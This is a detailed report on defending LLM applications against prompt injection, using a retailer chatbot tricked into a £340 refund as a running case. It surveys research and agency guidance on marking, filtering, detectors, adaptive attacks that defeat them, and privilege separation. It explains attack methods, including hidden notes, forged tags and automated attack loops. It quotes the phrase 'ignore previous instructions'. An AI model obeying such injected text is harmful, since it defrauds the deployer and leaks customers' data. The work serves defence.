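*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation for why some attacks still succeed. A model can resist an injection because it identifies the text as coming from a web page, which has no authority, or because the request resembles attacks it met in training. Only the first should protect it against unfamiliar attacks. To find out how models identify the source of text, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The training passages were identical except for their role labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect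 of the label. When text sounded like a user but was labelled as tool output, the classifiers mostly identified it as user text. The models seemed to judge where text came from by how it sounded, and injections succeeded more often when this confusion was stronger. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports a related failure, in which a model internally gives a user's request more weight than the system instruction that should outrank it.

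Guo and colleagues partly answer this, because their model also improved on tests quite unlike its training tasks, and memorised attack patterns would not easily explain that improvement. Ye and colleagues tested GPT-5-Mini but not the retrained version, so it is still unknown whether the training changed how the model represents the source of a text or only how it responds. Either way, the ranking is a learned tendency, and the retailer cannot rely on it as it would on a parameterised query.

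### Building the separation into the model

Other researchers want to change the model itself. An LLM first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an ordinary model gives a token the same embedding whether it comes from the deployer or an attacker. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) uses software to label each token as instruction or data according to its source, and rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees. An attacker cannot forge the label by typing a marker, because the label isn't part of the text.

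In one model the researchers examined, a simple classifier could tell instructions from data perfectly from the first layer on. Attacks succeeded less often but did not stop working. The average success rate across six small models fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The researchers tested only single exchanges, not long conversations. Their results suggest that reliably telling a model which text is data is not enough to stop it from obeying instructions in that text.

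A newer design also changes how the model uses the label. Before choosing each token, an LLM weighs the earlier ones through a process called attention, which runs in many parallel units called heads. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each head a set of gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, learned in training, that can reduce its attention to untrusted text. A head that mainly detects instructions can give almost no attention to a customer's email, while other heads still process it for information.

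To test the gates, the researchers trained another model to write injections. The strongest attacks succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights are public. That rate fell to 85% with an established form of defensive retraining and to 10% with the gates. On a larger Llama model, the gates cut the rate from 99% to 1%. The gated models kept nearly all of their ability on ordinary tasks. ASIDE did badly in the same comparison, although three researchers worked on both designs. It rarely produced usable tool calls and completed only 10% of the tasks on one agent benchmark.

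The gates still do not give the protection of a parameterised query. When Shilov and colleagues gave an attack access to the model's internal workings, it reached a 50% success rate against the gated model as well, using about three times as much computation as it needed without the gates. Someone attacking a rented chatbot would not normally have that access.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go beyond David C and argue that perfect prevention is mathematically impossible in ordinary models. They ask how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking only at the model's internal representations. If both kinds are equally common, the best possible guess is wrong with probability

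P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all, so any overlap means some errors. Untrusted text also has to reach the computations that decide on tool calls, or the model could not respond to it. Finally, an attacker can phrase the same content in endless ways, and training can cover only some of them. The researchers conclude that no defence inside such a model can guarantee that a change of wording will never change what the model authorises.

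The argument better supports the claim that prevention cannot be guaranteed than the claim that it is impossible. Training a model on a finite set of phrasings does not guarantee how it will treat a new one, but that does not mean some new phrasing will succeed. The last step of the proof treats the two as equivalent. The researchers also assume rather than prove the overlap in the model's later layers, citing measurements on one small model. They exclude models with enforced separation from the result and name ASIDE as an early example of what is needed. Injections still succeed against ASIDE, so a model that the theorem does not cover is not necessarily safe.

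Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not fully protect the retailer, because it works best for text that the application should only read, such as a web page to summarise. A support chatbot has to act on requests from outsiders, such as a customer's "Please send the replacement to my office". The hidden note in the espresso buyer's email also falsely states that the warehouse has received the machine. A model that ignored every command in the note could still treat that statement as true and pay the refund.

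### Falling success rates

Shilov and colleagues call prompt injection "largely unsolved" because attackers who adapt to a defence still get through, although they accept that newer models are much harder to attack than those of 2023. In their tests, a standard set of fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, but attacks trained against it succeeded up to 36% of the time.

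A lower rate of successful attacks makes some uses reasonable that were reckless three years ago, but it does not contradict David C's argument that nobody can promise complete prevention. Each successful attack can also do more damage even as the rate falls, if deployers respond to better models by giving them more tools.

### Deciding which uses can tolerate the risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a deployer has taken all its chosen measures. David C wants the people responsible for a system to know that prompt injection will always be part of this risk. He wants them to manage it through design, construction and operation, or else to consider whether the system is a good use for an LLM. In 2023 he had proposed the stricter test of designing the system so that the organisation would be content with the worst that the application's permissions allow.

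The retailer's worst case differs for each tool. The refund tool limits each payment to what the customer paid but sets no limit on the total, so an attacker could repeat a successful attack across many orders. If the retailer capped the chatbot's refunds at £500 a day, it would know the most it could lose in a day and might accept that as it accepts some shoplifting. In the worst case, the look-up tool gives an attacker every customer's name and home address, which the retailer cannot get back. The look-up tool may therefore be harder to justify than the refund tool, even though it only reads data.

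David C gives no method for estimating how likely an attack is to succeed, and measured success rates depend heavily on who is attacking. A sensible way to combine his two tests is to rely on these rates only where losses are small and recoverable, and to plan for the worst case elsewhere.

### Is the limit to low-risk tasks workable?

The six agencies' guidance limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than David C's position. The NCSC's summary, which New Business reprinted, does not weaken that limit.

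Many organisations already exceed that limit. ASD's ACSC and its partners say that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". They recommend putting high-risk agents in separate domains and requiring both human approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions. An organisation that kept to the limit would not need separate domains, because it would have no high-risk agents. By August 2026, the NCSC was recommending isolated environments and human oversight for "higher-risk deployments", according to Infosecurity Magazine.

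The agencies do not define "low-risk" either. They suggest classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but leave organisations to decide which actions qualify. A task can be riskier than it sounds. An agent that summarises email, for example, reads strangers' text and private correspondence together, and can leak the correspondence if it can also send data out.

Read literally, the limit would rule out the retailer's refund tool and even order look-up, which involves personal data. A business that wants an agent for those jobs will probably ignore an outright ban, and may then overlook the more useful advice around it.

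The limit works better as a rule about what an agent may do unsupervised, and other parts of the guidance support that reading. The agencies want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier activities on its own. They also recommend deploying agents in phases, with more access and independence as evidence accumulates, and cutting both back after failures. On this reading, the retailer could let the chatbot answer product questions alone, have it prepare refunds for staff to approve, and decide on each further permission separately. The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature", but do not say how to judge when that has happened.

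## Input handling: marking, cleaning and filtering untrusted text

The retailer can try to make hostile text less likely to work before it decides what its chatbot may do. Official guidance often fails to distinguish between three ways of doing this. *Marking* leaves a customer's text in the prompt but shows the model where it begins and ends. *Cleaning* applies the same fixed rules to all input, such as deleting invisible text or refusing very large files, regardless of whether the sender is hostile. *Filtering* uses a detector to examine each message and blocks the ones that look like attacks.

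A deployer can add all of them without retraining the model.

### Marking

The simplest kind of marking uses delimiters, which are symbols or labels placed around a piece of text. The retailer's software could put the tag `<customer_email>` before each email and `</customer_email>` after it. In the system prompt, the retailer would explain that text between these tags comes from a customer and that the model must not follow instructions in it. In the espresso attack, the note from the "returns department" would sit inside these tags, which would be evidence that it came from a customer. Labels in angle brackets are called XML tags, after a common data format. A prompt that puts each kind of content in its own labelled section is called a *structured prompt*.

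An attacker who guesses the tag's name can type the closing tag in the middle of an email, so that the rest seems to come from the retailer. The retailer's software should therefore delete anything resembling its own tags from incoming text. This stops the forgery reliably because ordinary software does the deleting, but an attacker can still persuade the model with text inside the tags.

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) proposed two stronger kinds of marking in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. *Datamarking* replaces every space in the untrusted text with an unusual symbol, so the buyer's question becomes `Do^you^sell^descaling^tablets?`. *Encoding* converts the whole text into a code such as base64, in which "refund" becomes `cmVmdW5k`. A capable model can still read the encoded text, but no part of the email now looks like the retailer's instructions.

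The Microsoft researchers tested all of this on OpenAI models from 2023 and earlier. They generated 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. GPT-3.5-Turbo followed the instruction about 60% of the time. A warning in the system prompt made little difference, but delimiters halved the rate. On summarisation tasks, datamarking reduced the rate to about 3% and encoding reduced it to zero. On question answering, the rates were 8% and 1.8% respectively.

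Encoding lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance on four standard language tests because the model made decoding mistakes, while datamarking did not lower it. Part of encoding's near-perfect score may therefore come from the model failing to decode the attacks correctly. GPT-4 handled encoded text on most of the tests, and Hines and colleagues recommended encoding only for models at least as capable as GPT-4.

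David C had this study in mind when he wrote for the NCSC that marking can make injection harder. He added that even XML tags can help, which fits the results, but tags were the weakest method in the study. Hines and colleagues advise against relying on them, noting that an attacker who learns the system prompt can insert delimiters too. The experiment used only variations on one simple attack, and nobody tried to get around the marking. The study is good evidence that marking stops careless attacks on older models.

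Researchers also disagree about why marking works. Hines and colleagues wanted to give the model a continuous signal of where the text came from. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version for an email assistant, in which the software inserts a marker every eight characters into the sender's name, the subject and the body. The researchers found that it worked mainly by breaking up the words of the injection, so the model received odd fragments instead of a familiar command. If that is right, the model has not learned whose text it is reading. The researchers also expected the method to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

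Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) went further with *structured queries*, which pass instructions and data to the model through two separate channels. This requires a model trained to treat the channels differently, which a retailer renting a chatbot cannot supply. Structured queries are easy to confuse with structured prompts, which a deployer can write in an afternoon.

### Cleaning and validation

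White text on a white background is easy to filter, because the retailer's software can compare the colour of the text with the background and drop whatever a human reader could not see. Hussain's *BSI: Guide to Avoiding Evasion Attacks on LLMs*, a summary of the German agency's November 2025 guide, lists other hiding places, including file metadata and compressed archives. The retailer can strip metadata and refuse ZIP files, since someone asking about an espresso machine has little reason to send one.

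Removing hidden text would give only limited protection here, because the chatbot answers the inbox without a human. The buyer hid the note, but it would reach the model just as well in ordinary black type. The buyer's only extra risk would be that somebody reads it later.

Validation means checking that an input has the expected form and rejecting it otherwise. It works very well on narrow fields, since nobody can fit an instruction into an order number that has to be eight digits. The retailer can extend this protection by removing free text it doesn't need. Delivery notes, for example, reach the model through the order records. The retailer could replace them with a menu of choices such as "leave with a neighbour", so that customers couldn't write to the model through that field.

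An email has no such form to check. A length limit would block a very long attack, but the note about the returned machine is a single paragraph, shorter than many honest complaints. Images can contain instructions too, but a photograph of a broken grinder is a normal thing to send to customer support. If the retailer refused all attachments, the chatbot could not look at receipts or damage. BSI warned in 2023 that reliable countermeasures also limit what the application can do, and this applies to most cleaning rules strict enough to be effective.

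### Filtering

A detector may be a list of forbidden phrases, a small model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text, or an LLM instructed to judge each message. Trained detectors usually produce a score, and the deployer chooses a threshold above which the software blocks the message. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages.

Suppose the retailer's detector gives the espresso buyer's email a high score. The software holds the email for a member of staff, and it never reaches the chatbot. But an honest customer could send almost the same email, saying that the warehouse signed for their machine last week but the website still shows it as missing, and asking for their £340. The two emails differ mainly in whether they are true, which a detector cannot check from the message alone.

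A general-purpose LLM may also recognise an injection when asked about it and still follow it in the middle of a task. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) therefore tests recognition and resistance separately. In the first test, sixteen models classified 18,350 web pages. In the second, models attempted ordinary tasks on the attacked pages, and the researchers checked whether they obeyed the injection.

### What the agencies ask for

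The guidance on AI agents by ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies covers both cleaning and filtering under "input management". The agencies recommend "robust input validation and sanitisation" for everything an agent receives. To detect malicious instructions, they recommend filters and "semantic analysis", which presumably means judging a text by its meaning and not just its words. They also want the system to confirm that it has interpreted the intent correctly before it acts, but they don't suggest how.

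They claim only that strong input management "can partially mitigate many common risks". They don't say which risks, by how much, or how many errors a filter may make, so almost any filter would satisfy the recommendation. They address marking elsewhere in the document, where they advise developers to structure the prompt with "a clear instruction hierarchy". A developer could take that to mean XML tags, a model trained to rank instructions, or both.

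David C accepts marking but warns against blocking known bad phrases. He distrusts products said to "stop" prompt injection but does not reject all detectors, and he allows that products combining such techniques may reduce the risk. The NCSC also co-wrote the guidance that calls for filters. Together, the two texts support buying a filter to catch what it can and designing the system on the assumption that it will miss some attacks. ICAEW lists "careful prompting" among the measures in the NCSC's August 2026 advice, alongside access controls and monitoring.

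BSI recommends both marking and filtering. According to Hussain, its guide advises deployers to separate system instructions from user data with structured prompts or delimiters, and to filter text before and after the model processes it. The guide also suggests a small baseline set of measures to start from. Hussain's examples from that set include structured prompts, labels on data and actions, and tight limits on what the model can do, but not filters. Starting with structured prompts before adding filters is sensible for a small business, because a structured prompt costs almost nothing and blocks no customers, though the evidence that it protects against prompt injection is weak.

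*Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025) reports that BSI's measures make attacks harder but do not guarantee immunity. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026) explains that BSI compiled its findings from public sources and checked that each countermeasure already exists in some tool or software library. That check shows the measures are available but does not establish whether they work.

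### Deny lists for words and for actions

The agencies' advice on deny lists appears to conflict because it refers to different lists. David C tells readers to be wary of deny lists, while the six agencies recommend them as "hard constraints" on agents.

David C is describing a list of banned phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". The software blocks any incoming message that contains one. He objects that an attacker can express the same thing in endless other ways. Such a list can also block harmless messages, such as one from a customer who writes "please ignore my previous email, I've found the receipt".

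Shire and Kim (2026) measured both problems in *PIDS-Bench*. As a baseline for a test of detectors, they wrote keyword rules covering attempts to override instructions, extract the system prompt, assign the model a role or disguise text by encoding it. The rules caught 3.5% of attacks and flagged 22.9% of a set of harmless prompts that discussed security or resembled instructions. They kept the rules deliberately simple. A longer list would catch more attacks, but it would probably flag more harmless text too.

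The six agencies' deny lists restrict what an agent may do. The retailer might forbid refunds to any card other than the one used for the purchase, or emails to more than one recipient. Software enforces the rule when the model calls the tool, so the attacker's wording makes no difference. This works because the chatbot has only a few tools, each with few inputs. An agent that can run any command on a computer is harder to restrict this way, since it may reach a forbidden result in a way nobody listed. For choosing tools, the agencies instead recommend listing the approved ones and forbidding all others.

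They list "rule-based filtering" among their recommended guardrails without saying whether the rules should apply to words or to actions, which could still mislead a hurried reader.

### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested what happens when the attacker knows about the defence and keeps trying. It covered 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. David C's post links to both this study and Microsoft's.

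The attacks ran in a loop in which a program proposed a text, tried it on the defended system, scored how close it came to succeeding, and used the best attempts to write better ones. Against most marking and filtering defences, the researchers used a version in which an LLM wrote the revisions. They also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

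The researchers tested marking and filters in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles messages, files and travel bookings while the attacker plants text in the output of the agent's tools. They used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and allowed the program up to 800 attempts at each. The table lists marking as *spotlighting*. *Prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. The last four rows are detectors.

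| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
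| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. The adaptive attack succeeded in three quarters of the scenarios when the model was undefended, so testing with only the fixed attack would have made the undefended model look safe.

Marking left Gemini 2.5 Pro about as vulnerable to attack as before. It may have helped GPT-5 Mini, where the attack success rate fell from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless conclude that defences of this kind add no robustness, and report that results varied a lot between runs. They describe the spotlighting they tested as special delimiters, so their result applies more directly to XML tags than to datamarking or encoding.

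Of the detectors, PIGuard was the most effective against attacks. But with either PIGuard or Protect AI in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed barely half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a detector. PromptGuard hardly interfered with legitimate work but did little to stop attacks.

The defences raised the number of attempts the program typically needed to find a text that worked, from 13 against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro to 14 with marking, 30 with Protect AI and 46 with PIGuard. Even 46 attempts are few enough that the espresso buyer could email them all in an evening.

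That comparison somewhat overstates what a customer could do, because the program could see the detector's score after each attempt and a customer cannot. The human competitors had less information than the program. They could watch the agent's steps but were not told whether a defence was in place, and they still beat every challenge. Some detectors are also free to download, so an attacker can practise in private before writing to the retailer.

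Two of the defences relied on a test that the attacker was not supposed to know about. One of them, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they must have come from the untrusted text. On one model, the attack program beat MELON 76% of the time without a description of the method. With the description, it found texts that had no harmful effect when the agent was summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

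### Why fixed tests mislead

A fixed test set consists of existing attacks, often ones that worked on earlier models. Designers train a defence on such attacks or adjust it until the attacks stop working. An attack success rate of 1% then means that 1% of the attacks in the set still get through. It is weak evidence of how well the defence would stop new attacks, which a real attacker can write. Nasr and colleagues observed that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break.

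Averages also matter less to an attacker than to a tester. The tester counts how many attacks fail, whereas the attacker needs one success and can throw the failures away. Suppose a detector stops 95% of hostile messages, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 14 messages gets past it is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%.

An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than that. Even if the note gets past the detector, the model may ignore it and not issue a refund, but the attacker can learn from those failures too.

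Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office business, such as an extra step that company policy supposedly required. The false note from the returns department is similar. Nasr and colleagues argue that detectors could not flag such text without also flagging a lot of harmless text.

They still considered detectors "useful—but limited". A detector is easy to install and can block opportunistic attacks, but adding more detectors did not solve the problem because the study's attacks could get past several at once. The models tested are now more than a year old and newer ones resist better, but Shilov and colleagues found the same difference between fixed and adaptive attacks when they tested GPT-5.6 Luna.

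### Detectors on unfamiliar text

A detector can do badly on messages that differ from its training examples, even when nobody is trying to evade it. *PromptSentinel-X*, a 2026 detector, scored 98.49% accuracy with 0.5% false alarms on a test set of 465 records. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which presents a competing tool, argues that detectors achieve such figures "by construction", because the training and test examples come from the same collection.

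In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works for the security company Zenity, measured how much this matters. Fomin gathered 18 collections of attacks and harmless text, about 105,000 samples in all. The detectors used a model's internal activity as input instead of the text. Fomin first trained and tested them in the usual way, with examples from every collection in both training and testing, and then again with one whole collection held back for the test.

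The measure was the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On one Llama model, the AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 with unfamiliar collections. Across four models, the usual test overstated the AUC by 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

This is partly because the detectors had learned to recognise which collection a message came from. Several of the 18 collections contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a detector can score well by recognising that a message is formatted like an office email from a harmless collection, without learning anything about attacks. When Fomin trained a classifier to identify the collection a sample came from, it was right 96.6% of the time. A detector that relies on these cues may do worse on a retailer's inbox, which would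 be unfamiliar to it.

Shire and Kim looked more closely at false alarms. They tested four publicly downloadable detectors, at their default settings, on a standard set of attacks and on 1,472 harmless prompts chosen to be difficult. Some of these prompts came from public collections of conversations and instructions and were selected because they touched on security or on instructing AI. The researchers wrote the rest to resemble attacks.

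| Detector | Attacks caught | Difficult harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 37% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42% | 18% |
| Protect AI | 86% | 22% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94% | 80% |

PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard are meant to catch more than prompt injection, which may explain why they missed so much. The false-alarm figures would be lower for a kitchen shop's ordinary mail, which rarely mentions system prompts.

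The researchers also trained three detectors. The best flagged only 1.2% of harmless prompts when these resembled its training data, but 31% of the difficult harmless prompts from public collections. None of the three could separate attacks from harmless text well at any threshold that flagged fewer than 10% of those public prompts. Most of the wrongly flagged prompts got high scores. In one run of the best detector, about a third of all the difficult harmless prompts scored at least 0.9 out of 1.

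Training on more harmless prompts that resemble attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers had written, but not on those from public collections. A supplier's false-alarm rate is therefore a poor guide for the retailer until someone has tested the detector on a sample of the shop's own messages. Shire and Kim used only fixed attacks in English, so detection rates would probably be lower against a determined attacker.

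### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a detector that performs as advertised can overwhelm a small business with false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose the retailer receives 100,000 messages, 10 of them malicious, and its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. Those rates are close to the best result Shire and Kim obtained under favourable conditions, but they would still produce about 1,000 false alarms.

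- Attacks caught: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, so 9 or 10.
- Harmless messages flagged: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000.

The retailer ends up with about 1,009 flagged messages, of which fewer than 1 in 100 is an attack. In general, if a share *p* of messages is malicious, the detector catches a share *d* of them and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the proportion of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

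When *p* is tiny, the result depends almost entirely on *f*. Raising detection from 95% to 100% would catch at most one more attack and would not reduce the thousand false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave about 100 false alarms, and roughly 1 alarm in 12 would then be real. For half the alarms to be real, the retailer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%, far below any rate in the tests above.

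The effect of these false alarms depends on what happens to flagged messages. If the software deletes them, a thousand customers get no answer. If staff spend two minutes on each, the work takes about 34 hours, nearly all of it spent reading harmless messages. People who see a hundred false alarms for each real attack also tend to stop looking carefully, and the note about the returned espresso machine is easy to mistake for an honest complaint.

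A less disruptive option is to let the chatbot answer flagged messages without access to the refund tool. A thousand customers would still get answers to their questions about descaling tablets, and only those who wanted refunds would have to wait for a human. The detector's mistakes would then do much less harm, although an attack it missed would still reach a chatbot able to pay refunds.

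## Privilege separation: limiting what a manipulated chatbot can do

Some hostile messages will get past any filter, so the retailer must also limit what a manipulated chatbot can do. Three controls help. *Least privilege* gives a component only the access its task needs. *Per-user authorisation* uses ordinary software to check, before each action, whether the person the chatbot is serving may take that action on that record. *Privilege separation* splits the system so that the part that reads untrusted content cannot use powerful tools. It is easy to install one of these controls and wrongly assume that it includes the others.

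### Each control can hold while the others fail

Suppose the retailer applies only least privilege. The chatbot can look up orders, send email and pay refunds, but it cannot change prices, delete records or read the payroll, which limits the worst-case damage. However, it needs all three tools for its job, so the espresso buyer can still use the hidden note to get £340, and a stranger can still ask for another customer's address.

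If per-user authorisation is the only safeguard, customers log in and the order tools accept only order numbers from their own accounts. This protects the other customer's address but not the £340, because the espresso machine is on the buyer's own account. If a developer has left an unnecessary tool connected, such as one that issues gift vouchers, attackers can use it to send themselves vouchers.

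Privilege separation alone would stop the espresso attack. A model with no tools reads the email and fills in a short form with the type of request and an order number. A second component has the tools but sees only the form and the order record, so the note about the warehouse never reaches it. But if the look-up tool accepts any order number, an attacker can get a stranger's details without any injection, by putting the stranger's order number in an ordinary request.

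*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. A user asks a booking assistant to reserve a table for three, then asks whether a friend called John has any bookings that week, claiming to be planning a surprise party. If the assistant can see only the calendars the user can see, it cannot find out, whatever reason the user gives. But a hotel description containing malicious instructions could still get the assistant to book an expensive suite, because the user is allowed to book one.

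Per-user authorisation depends on knowing who the user is, and the model should not decide that. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises that an LLM should never authenticate users and that software outside it should decide and enforce access, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance* (2024). If the chatbot did the authentication, anyone who could get it to accept them as Ana would get Ana's order history. The support inbox needs particular care because a sender can forge the address on an email. The retailer could reply with a link to its login page before revealing anything about an order.

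### The privilege-drop rule

In his December 2025 post for the NCSC, David C described an "attractively simple approach" from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this approach, when an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A model that reads email from unknown outsiders should therefore not have access to privileged tools, since those outsiders would not be given that access themselves.

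To apply the rule, the retailer can work out what the sender could do without a chatbot. A customer can ask questions, open a return and see their own orders after logging in, but cannot issue themselves a £340 refund. While the espresso email is in the prompt, the chatbot may therefore open a return but not issue a refund, whatever instructions the hidden note contains. In the scenario by ASD's ACSC and its partners, an insider got a software-update agent to delete firewall logs. The rule would have prevented this too, because the agent would have had only the insider's own rights, which did not include deleting logs.

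David C's version covers text from one party, but many prompts mix text from several. The natural extension is to let the model keep only the privileges that all the writers share. If the writers hold the sets of privileges P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ, the model should hold

P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ.

This quickly becomes restrictive. Suppose Ana logs in, asks about her order and then asks about a coffee grinder, and the application adds a stranger's review of the grinder to the prompt. The reviewer is not allowed to look up Ana's order, so the chatbot has to lose access to it until the software removes the review from the conversation. If Ana's address is already in the prompt, an injection in the review could still try to leak it through a link, even after the chatbot loses the look-up tool. The retailer would do better to have another model read the reviews separately.

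The security consultancy NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* similarly argues that the functions a model can call should change with the data in its prompt. ANSSI had given blunter advice in April 2024, when it strongly recommended limiting or even prohibiting automated actions that an AI system triggers from "uncontrolled inputs", such as emails or data from the internet. This advice is easier to follow because nobody has to work out each writer's privileges. However, it gives less help in deciding which actions can stay automatic, and a retailer could reasonably want the chatbot to open returns by itself.

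### What the agencies recommend on access

Software cannot apply access rights to what a model has learned in training, so ANSSI recommends training a model only on data that its users may legitimately see. A database of retrieved documents can apply access rights, if the product supports them, and ANSSI wants designers to settle this before the project begins. The retailer would therefore keep order records in the database and never train the chatbot on them. ANSSI also wants the system to check authorisation as well as identity when the AI connects to other applications. For bought products, it advises access reviews that start when the organisation activates the product and could repeat monthly, because an update may change the settings. Its advice on least privilege and temporary login tokens applies to the developers and administrators of an AI system, not to the chatbot's own tools.

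BSI's November 2025 guide contains two similar-sounding measures. According to Hussain, the "least privilege principle" gives the LLM only the permissions it needs, while "Model Action Privilege Minimization" limits the actions it can trigger to those the use case requires. The retailer could apply the first by giving the chatbot a database account that can read orders but not supplier contracts, and the second by disconnecting the refund tool. Hussain lists the second among BSI's baseline measures.

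Minimising actions is a good starting point for a small business because it needs no detector or second model. Unlike the privilege-drop rule, it gives the chatbot the same tools whoever wrote the message. A retailer that wants automated refunds could keep the refund tool under BSI's measure, since the use case requires it, and would still lose £340 to the espresso buyer. The privilege-drop rule would remove the tool whenever the prompt contained a customer's text.

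ANSSI and BSI concede in their joint zero-trust paper that "residual risks may remain" even if an organisation follows every principle, according to Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025). The article credits France's data protection authority instead of ANSSI.

ASD's ACSC and its five partner agencies pay more attention to how long access lasts. In one of their scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only at launch. An attacker later compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions. To prevent this, the agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, "just-in-time" credentials for high-impact actions,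 and a central service that checks authorisation for each request. They also want to stop agents from changing their own privileges.

The retailer could issue a credential that allows one refund on one order and expires after two minutes, so it would be useless to a thief who stole it the next day. Short-lived credentials do much less against prompt injection, because the hijacked chatbot uses the credential during the job the software issued it for. They mainly protect against theft and against permissions that nobody remembers to remove.

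The same guidance comes closer to privilege separation when it recommends dividing duties among roles "such as 'Orchestrator', 'Reader' and 'Actuator'", with clear boundaries between them. The agencies don't define these roles, but presumably the reader takes in content, the actuator carries out actions and the orchestrator assigns the work. The agencies also call for strict controls on what one agent hands to another but don't specify them, and the protection depends on what those controls are. If the reader passes on a free-text summary of the espresso email, the summary can include the false note. Elsewhere the agencies advise that LLM agents "should consider the trust level of data sources" when making decisions. This is weaker than David C's advice, since a manipulated model may misjudge that trust level.

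In its May 2026 paper on the Model Context Protocol, the NSA adds that connected components share context, and that organisations cannot patch the resulting problems at a single interface. For example, a tool that fetches product reviews and a tool that sends email may each have sensible permissions, but together they let a reviewer influence the emails the retailer sends to customers. The retailer therefore has to review its tools in combination as well as individually.

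### Six ways to keep untrusted text away from tools

David C refers designers to two research papers for more detailed designs, the one by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues and an earlier one by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, which describes a system called CaMeL. The papers share some authors.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they rely on current language models. They instead ask which narrower agents can be both useful and safe. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six design patterns that follow this principle to different degrees.

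The most restrictive is the *action selector*. The model reads a request and chooses from a fixed list of actions, but never receives their results. The retailer's list might include sending a tracking link, opening a return form and passing the message to staff. An injection could make the model choose the wrong action but could not add one to the list. The drawback is that someone has to think of every useful action in advance.

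In *plan-then-execute*, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted data, and software then follows the list. If someone asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and email the boss. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a recipient, but it can change what the email contains. Harmless-looking tools can also do damage when an attacker controls their inputs. If a plan allows an assistant to find and move files, an injection might make it find confidential ones and move them to a public drive.

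BSI also recommends this pattern, which Hussain describes as breaking complex tasks into verifiable sub-steps. That description omits that the protection depends on the chatbot making its plan before it reads untrusted text. If it planned after reading the espresso email, it could break the job into steps and still pay the refund.

*Map-reduce* sends each document to a separate model that has no tools and may give only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Ordinary software then combines the answers, or a second model does so after software has checked their format. The retailer could have a separate model read each product review and tick boxes such as "easy to clean" or "noisy", then use software to count the ticks. A hostile review could produce the wrong ticks, as any fake review can, but it could not alter how the system reads the other reviews.

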